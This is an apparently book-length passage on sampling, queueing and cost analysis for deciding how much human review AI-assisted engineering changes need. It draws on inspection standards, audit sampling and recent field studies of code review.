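Twenty clean results show only that the failure rate is below about 14%. A process that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 20 deployments without a failure. A process that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance, but if the count restarts after each failure, it will reach 20 in a row after about 72 deployments on average. The limit on rejections adds little with only 20 deployments, because a single rejection is already 5%.

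Twenty is a minimum, and the compliance staff can insist on more. But "clean" means only that monitoring detected no problem, and monitoring would not detect an undersized relief valve that has never had to open. The valve firm should count only changes that someone has checked thoroughly.

Meta's RADAR uses a period of time as well as a count. Adams and colleagues report that each runbook, or prepared prompt, needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. It must also have merged a minimum number of changes, which they do not state. The minimum matters because a 60-day record is stronger evidence when it contains more changes. A runbook that merged 10 changes a day would have 600 in its record, enough to show an incident rate below 0.5%. One that merged 2,000 a day, Meta's highest daily limit, would have 120,000, enough to show a rate below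 1 in 40,000.

These figures cover only harm that somebody noticed and recorded as an incident. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident. They don't describe routinely re-reviewing a random sample of merged changes, which would help fill this gap.

### How factories change the level of inspection

Manufacturers have had formal rules for tightening and relaxing inspection for decades. In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector checks a random sample from each batch, or *lot*, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the number of defective items in the sample. NIST, the American standards institute, traces the international standard, ISO 2859, to a US military standard of 1963. Such a scheme combines normal, tightened and reduced sampling plans with rules for switching between them.

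The next table gives an invented example for large lots.

| Plan | Items sampled | Defective items allowed | Chance of accepting a lot with 1% defective | Chance of accepting a lot with 5% defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 | 2 | 95% | 23% |
| Tightened | 80 | 1 | 81% | 9% |
| Reduced | 32 | 1 | 96% | 52% |

Tightening inspection here requires no extra sampling but rejects more good lots. The reduced plan requires 48 fewer inspections per lot but accepts more than half of the bad lots, so it suits only a producer with a good record.

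The last version of the military standard, the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), starts with normal inspection and then applies these rules:

- **Normal to tightened:** two lots out of five or fewer in a row fail.
- **Tightened to normal:** five lots in a row pass.
- **Normal to reduced:** ten lots in a row pass, their samples contain few enough defects, production is steady, and someone in charge wants the reduction.
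- **Reduced to normal:** one lot fails, or production becomes irregular.
- **Stop:** five lots fail during tightened inspection. Sampling resumes only after the producer has taken corrective action.

A producer needs ten good lots to earn reduced inspection and loses it after one bad lot. The rules apply separately to each class of defect, so the valve firm could relax its checks for misleading variable names without relaxing those for wrong relief areas.

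Later standards changed some details. *MIL-STD-1916*, another American military standard, allows a return from tightened to normal inspection only after the producer has also corrected the cause of the defects. This is sensible, because five good lots may be luck. In the ISO version, a producer qualifies for reduced inspection when a "switching score" reaches 30, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*.

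The third edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds *skip-lot* inspection, in which inspectors check only randomly chosen lots from a producer with consistently good results. In *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), Vandenbemden points out that "supplier" in the revised switching rules includes internal suppliers, who pass work from one process to another. An operator and her AI model would fit that description.

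The valve firm could treat each month's unflagged changes of one kind as a lot and review a sample from it. If the sample fails, the firm would hold back the whole lot and check every change in it. This works only if the firm samples before release, whereas RADAR and GAIE mostly build their records from what happens after release.

Accepting a lot does not measure its quality. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) argues that acceptance sampling should also provide information about the actual state of the product, and suggests adding procedures for this to the ISO standards. A firm that records only "accepted" each month discards the counts it needs to estimate its defect rate.

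### Sampling in an audit

An auditor, by contrast, usually wants to know whether an existing claim is true. ISO 2859-4 (ISO, 2020) provides sampling plans for testing a declared quality level. Most of these plans limit the risk of contradicting a correct declaration to 5% or less.

This gives the benefit of the doubt to whoever made the claim. Suppose the valve firm claims that at most 1% of its unflagged changes are defective, and an auditor checks 50. Even if exactly 1% were defective, the auditor would find two or more defects 9% of the time, so the auditor can contradict the claim only after finding three. If the true rate were 5%, the auditor would still find fewer than three more than half the time. A client should therefore ask whether the evidence supports the firm's claim or just fails to contradict it. If the auditor finds no defects in the 50 changes, the strongest claim the evidence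 supports is that the defect rate is below 5.8%.

Financial auditors also use *monetary-unit sampling*, in which every dollar in the accounts has the same chance of selection, so a $100,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. The valve firm could similarly make a change's chance of selection proportional to the number of vessels it affects.

### Tightening after one bad result

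| Scheme | What earns lighter review | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense rules | Ten accepted lots, few defects in the samples, steady production | One rejected lot, or irregular production |
| RADAR, for one runbook | 60 days without an incident, few reverts and rejections, enough merged changes | An incident; Meta can also block the runbook permanently |
| GAIE | 20 clean deployments, no anomalies, few rejections, compliance approval | An anomaly, security incident, wider scope, new regulation or new link to a regulated function |

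All three make it harder to relax review than to tighten it. The drawback is that a single bad result may be due to chance. If the valve firm tightened review whenever its monthly sample of 50 contained a defect, it would do so about once every eight months even if its defect rate stayed the same. If it instead waited for two bad months out of five, it would have about a 12% chance of tightening review in any given five months.

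For serious defects, the faster rule is still better. Tightening review by mistake means some extra reviews for a few months, but waiting for a second bad result could allow the firm to release another faulty relief calculation. The firm should also find out why nothing flagged the defect and search for similar changes it has already released.

### When a record expires

A clean record is evidence about the process that produced it. The Department of Defense required each lot to contain items of a single type, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. ISO applies its rules separately to each producer and production process. For AI-assisted work, the process includes the model, the prompt, the tools around the model and the type of task. Jarmak argues that changing the model version, prompts or tools reopens the question the record was meant to settle.

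If one person approved all the work, the record reflects that person's habits as well as the model's reliability. The record must include rejected and abandoned work, because a list of completed changes leaves out many of the failures.

GAIE's list of events that tighten review does not include a new model or prompt, so a firm could earn lighter review with one model and keep it after switching to another. A 60-day window like Meta's limits how long old results count, but a new model would still start with the previous model's record unless the firm restarted the count.

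Frequent model changes limit how much a firm can learn about each one. If the valve firm samples 50 changes a month and changes models every four months, it will never have more than 200 results for one model. Even if all 200 are clean, the firm can conclude only that the defect rate is below 1.5%.

Starting from nothing with each new model may seem wasteful, especially when the new model is better, so a reasonable compromise is to return to normal review rather than the strictest level, run the existing set of planted defects through the new arrangement, and take larger samples for the first few weeks. The same applies to a new risk-scoring model, because it can look the same from outside while sending different cases to people, as Jarmak observes of monitors in general.

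### Failures too rare to count

Some work has no useful record. ISO (2020) has a separate standard, ISO 2859-2, for isolated lots and short series because the switching rules do not apply to them. Tan also excludes one-off engineering work from statistical acceptance because it has no recurring population to sample.

Other work recurs, but its failures are so costly that a firm has no practical way to show they are rare enough to justify dropping review. Suppose the valve firm wants to drop the $150 second review for changes that affect relief areas. At the earlier figure of $5,000 per vessel, a wrong conversion factor in a program that sizes 1,000 vessels has an expected cost of $5 million. If the reviewer finds 30% of the remaining defects, the review pays for itself unless fewer than 1 in 10,000 changes are defective. To show that defects are that rare, the firm would need about 30,000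 thoroughly checked changes with no defects, which would take 125 years at 20 such changes a month.

The military standard has about the same limit. The Department of Defense warns that its sampling plans are unsuitable for defect rates below 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

Jarmak recommends deciding in advance what increase in failures would make lighter review unacceptable, then calculating how many observations it would take to detect that increase. If the work will never produce that many, its record cannot justify lighter review, even if there have been no failures so far. The book proposes always requiring human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage.

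The valve firm could still reduce the reviewer's work by using a check that settles each case individually. For example, it could automatically compare each conversion factor with an approved table. This check does not need a long record to justify it, because it tests the factor itself instead of predicting how often factors are wrong. A second person should review any change to the table.

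## What review costs in money, delay and missed defects

The valve firm's operators leave 12 defective changes among the 1,000 they accept each month. Suppose an escaped defect costs the firm $50,000 on average and a second review costs $150. The second reviewer works independently and finds 60% of the defects in the changes he reads. The firm could rely on its operators alone, send him all 1,000 changes, or send him only the 108 or so that its triggers flag.

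| Policy | Cost of second reviews | Defects that escape | Total monthly cost | Total if he finds only 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators only | $0 | 12 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Second review of everything | $150,000 | 4.8 | $390,000 | $570,000 |
| Second review of flagged changes | $16,000 | 6.2 | $328,000 | $472,000 |

The totals leave out the operators' own checks, which cost the same under every policy, and the small cost of running the triggers.

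Reviewing everything takes 892 more reviews than reviewing only the flagged changes and finds about 1.4 more defects. Finding each extra defect costs about $93,000, so full review is the cheapest policy only if an escaped defect costs more than that. Reviewing the flagged changes is worthwhile if an escaped defect costs more than about $2,800.

These results assume the triggers flag 80% of the defective changes. If they flagged fewer than about 63%, full review would be cheaper even at $50,000 a defect.

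The last column shows the effect of shared error. If the second reviewer finds only 30% of what the operators missed, full review saves $30,000 a month compared with having no second reviewer. If he finds less than 25%, it costs more than it saves. Shared error also doubles the cost per defect at which full review becomes the cheapest policy, from $93,000 to about $186,000. For a program whose defects cost $100,000 each, the firm should review everything if the reviewer is independent, but only the flagged changes if he tends to miss the same defects as the operators.

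Fixing the shared error would be better still. If a separate calculation costs $250 and brings the catch rate back to 60%, using it on the flagged changes would bring the total to $339,000. That is $133,000 less than the $472,000 total with ordinary reviews of the same changes, even though the checking itself costs about $11,000 more.

### Why queues grow so quickly

Those totals treat every review as instant. In practice, changes wait. Suppose a reviewer can do 10 checks a day on average, changes arrive at random times, and some checks take much longer than others. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

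*T* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*) days,

where *μ* is the number of checks the reviewer can do in a day and *λ* is the number of changes that arrive.

| Arrivals a day | Average time to finish | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a day adds 19% to the reviewer's work but makes each change take four times as long. A reviewer can't save idle time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon, and when he has little slack, each busy spell leaves a backlog that takes days to clear. At 10 arrivals a day, the backlog grows without limit. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation of software teams, finds the same steep growth in waiting time as reviewers approach capacity.

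If the valve firm reviews everything, about 48 changes arrive each working day. With five reviewers who each have their own queue, each gets about 9.5 a day, and a change takes two days. At $100 per change per day of delay, this adds about $200,000 a month and cancels nearly all of full review's advantage over having no second reviewer. A sixth reviewer would cost about $31,500 a month at the same rate of pay and cut delay costs by more than $150,000. Going back to five because the six have time to spare would therefore cost the firm far more than it saved.

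The firm could also cut the average time to just under half a day, without hiring anyone, by having all five reviewers share one queue. But this works only if each reviewer can judge every kind of change. Reviewsaur, a company that sells review tools, studied 261 code repositories and reports in *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) that one person gives 40% of the approvals in a typical repository. Such a repository depends heavily on that person's queue, even if the company employs many engineers.

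Occasional long jobs also lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team that either does tasks manually or reviews AI drafts, some of which contain errors that come back later as extra work. In their model, the average wait before work on a task begins is

*W* = *λ* × *E*[*S*²] / (2 × (1 − *ρ*)),

where *S* is the working time a task takes, *E*[*S*²] is the average of its square, and *ρ* is the share of the team's time in use. Squaring gives the rare long jobs a lot of weight.

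For example, suppose one task arrives per hour on average, and doing it manually always takes 48 minutes. The average task then waits 1.6 hours before work on it starts. With AI, a review takes 30 minutes, but 2% of tasks come back and need eight hours of repairs. The average working time per task falls by 17%, to about 40 minutes, but the average wait rises to 2.5 hours. A firm that measured only working time would miss the longer wait.

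AI can still shorten the wait if the team was already close to its limit. With 19% more arrivals in the same example, the wait is 7.9 hours for manual work and 4.7 hours with AI, because tasks take less human time on average. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI can rescue an overloaded team only if review and expected repairs together take less human time than manual work, and only if the team uses AI for enough of its tasks.

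### Review times in the field

The largest study so far suggests that software companies have run into this problem. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared companies before and after they adopted AI coding tools, using differences in their adoption dates. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, AI agents raised the number of proposed changes by 23%. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, included more comments and more often led to revisions.

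The authors updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the new figures, from 655 firms:

| After adopting AI agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Proposed changes | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
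| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |

If "active review" meant only the time reviewers spent working, the rise in the number of changes and in the time per change would more than double reviewers' hours. The estimated increase in review labour is much smaller, so the active review figure probably includes pauses while authors revise their changes.

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had previously argued that most teams were starting to approve code without properly reviewing it, but withdrew that claim after reading the paper. It is plausible that the bottleneck exists because reviewers are catching bad code and sending it back, but a count of bug reports is a weak test of this. Bug reports are a poor measure of outages, as Woodruff acknowledges, and firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than others.

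Other evidence also suggests that people are the limiting factor. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* cites earlier research in which review times rose 91% while delivery stayed flat. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This means that if AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, firms would raise their ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%, because the two are poor substitutes.

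Using AI to review code has not obviously made it easier for developers to keep up with reviews. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said easier. Most of those who used AI for review thought it had made their reviews better and faster, but they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't use it, perhaps because overloaded people are quicker to try an AI reviewer. Only about 9% of the developers who received the survey answered it, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

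Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, the median review time for changes handled by RADAR, which approves low-risk changes automatically, was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. They also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". This can't be an ordinary percentage reduction, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, a reduction of about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, a reduction of about 70%.

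Neither figure shows how much time RADAR saved. RADAR picks simple changes, which people would probably also have approved quickly. Removing those changes from the human queue leaves people with harder ones, which makes the human median look worse.

### Approving in a hurry

A backlog also changes how people review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents felt more pressure to review quickly than before AI-assisted coding, compared with 13% who felt less. One developer told the researchers that people "want an approval, they don't want a review". In the same survey, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said this happened less often.

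Reviewsaur found that 62% of approvals in its sample of 77,949 merged changes had no comment, and that the share in the same repositories had risen by 8.5 percentage points since 2022. This does not prove that reviewers are careless, since a reviewer may read a sound change carefully and have nothing to say. The study also found 509 approvals that came faster than anyone could have read the change, a small share of the total that includes only the most blatant cases.

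Bartolucci and Vivo argue that skimming can be rational. When other tasks are waiting, each extra minute on one draft delays all of them, so the best policy in their model is to check fewer drafts and spend less time on each. But the model measures the harm from a missed error by the staff time needed to repair it. That may be fair for a badly worded customer e-mail. With a relief valve, most of the harm falls on the people near the vessel, and a long queue does not reduce it.

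Skimming also looks like a saving in the accounts. Suppose the valve firm's reviewers, under pressure to clear the queue, spend half as long on each of the 1,000 changes and find 40% of the defects instead of 60%. The firm immediately sees that it has spent $75,000 less on review. But it also lets through 2.4 more defects, which cost $120,000 and which the firm may not discover for years.

One remedy is to limit how much work reaches the reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes are very costly, sets a fixed cap on review time per period. Work above the cap does not go to the reviewers, so they never have to rush. The paper also proves that if demand for review keeps growing at a steady rate and capacity does not, the share of work that reviewers can accept must fall towards zero. If the valve firm's output doubled every year, for example, the share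 a fixed team could review would halve each year. The firm would then have to hire reviewers, produce less, or find automatic checks it can trust. It should not release the excess unreviewed just because the queue is full.

### Lost skill and lost knowledge

Sending reviewers only the difficult cases saves money now but may cause the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in 1983. The problem gets worse with each generation, because only the first supervisors of automated plants had learned by running them manually.

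A second reviewer at the valve firm who has read thousands of ordinary unit conversions may notice at once when one looks odd. A reviewer who joins after the firm introduces triggers sees a tenth as many changes, and few of the routine ones. If this lack of practice eventually lowered the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to below about 47%, reviewing only flagged changes would cost more than reviewing everything with reviewers who still caught 60% of defects. Nobody has measured this effect in code review, so the firm should track its own catch rate with planted defects.

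Reviews also teach people who are not yet experts. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% agreed that review felt less like an opportunity for mentoring than it used to, and 19% disagreed. One reason is that the author may pass the reviewer's comments to an AI model, which makes the corrections without the author learning anything.

Review also spreads knowledge of the product. Wang describes building a shared understanding of the code as the second job of review, after finding faults. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees was reluctant to automate review fully because it was the main way to find out what was happening in the product. The survey found no clear overall decline in this benefit, as 43% said that review had become less useful for understanding the code and 38% disagreed. But *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers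 and managers in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored that survey.

If fewer people know the code, the review queue would eventually grow longer. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. If fewer people read the code this year, fewer will be qualified to review it next year, and the firm will find it harder to share work among its reviewers.

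Adams and colleagues say the trade-off between efficiency and shared knowledge is currently favourable at Meta, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. That makes sense for mechanical edits, since nobody learns much from them. Adams and colleagues mention a network analysis that supports their claim but do not present its results, and they warn that the balance may shift as automation expands.

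### Undoing mistakes instead of preventing them

Some software teams make a serious argument that they can release changes with little human review as long as they can undo them quickly. Reviewers miss some defects, but *rollback*, or returning to the previous version, can stop the damage from almost any faulty change, including one that no reviewer would have caught. Review also delays every change, while rollback is needed only for the few bad ones.

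The loss from an escaped defect is roughly

*L* = *h* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *I*,

where *h* is the harm per hour, *t*₁ is the time it takes to notice the fault, *t*₂ is the time it takes to undo the change, and *I* is any harm that remains afterwards. Suppose a fault on a website costs $2,000 an hour, someone notices it in half an hour, and the team undoes it in another 15 minutes. If nothing else is lost, *L* is $1,500. With the valve firm's defect rates and costs, even a review of only the flagged changes would not be worth its price. Releasing each change to a few customers first would reduce *h* further.

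Rollback shortens *t*₂, but it doesn't help with a fault that nobody notices or with harm that has already happened. Restoring the old valve program would not replace the undersized valves that clients had already installed, and the same is true of any hardware already shipped. Nor could rollback undo a structural failure such as the collapse of the Miami footbridge, whose outside design review had cost $61,000.

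Software can also do permanent damage. The bug that Anthropic's review system found at an outside company was wiping stored encryption keys. Restoring the old code would have stopped the wiping, but without a backup the company could not have recovered the keys or any data that only those keys could unlock. A leak of personal data is similar, since restoring the old code does not undo the exposure. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* therefore uses a sensible test of reversibility, which is whether a firm can roll back the code without harming customers.

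Undoing the code itself may become harder as the pace of change increases. Newman and colleagues describe several interdependent changes in progress at once, so developers could not tell what merging one would do. If other work already relies on a faulty change, removing the change may break that work too. A team that relies on rollback should practise it on real changes and still require review before release wherever *I* could be large.

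### Checking whether a saving is real

According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's model predicts that software output will rise 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Managers who believe these forecasts will press for faster review, whether or not the forecasts are accurate. Woodruff warns that approval times fall both when reviewers have better tools and when a company approves more work without looking at it.

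The Claude Code team tries to guard against this by counting the time people spend fixing bad code as well as reviewing changes. Wang reports that the team tracks the number of human approvals and comments per change and how long each change waits for a person. If reverts or incidents rise, the team concludes that it has moved work from reviewing to fixing instead of saving it.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
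|---|---|---|
| Human time per change | Checking, reviewing and later repairs, including work by other teams | It falls when reviewers skim |
| Waiting time | The median and the slowest 5% | It falls when a firm stops requiring review |
| Reverts | The total as well as the share of changes | Teams may repair a fault without reverting the change |
| Incidents | The number and the harm each one caused | Silent faults never become incidents |
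| Defects found by later tiers | Serious defects found by the second reviewer, outside evaluators and clients | It falls when later tiers check less |

The first two measures show what the firm saves, and the others show what it may be losing. Reverts and incidents reveal many of a website's faults within days. They reveal almost nothing about the valve program, so the firm has to rely on what later tiers find there. Those numbers are comparable only if the firm keeps the amount and quality of the later tiers' checking steady.

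The firm can also work out in advance how many extra defects would cancel a saving. Reviewing only the flagged changes instead of everything saves about $134,000 a month in review costs. At $50,000 a defect, the saving disappears if more than 2.7 additional defects escape each month. The expected number is 1.4, but it could rise to 2.7 if the triggers or reviewers become less effective, without any change in the firm's costs that month.
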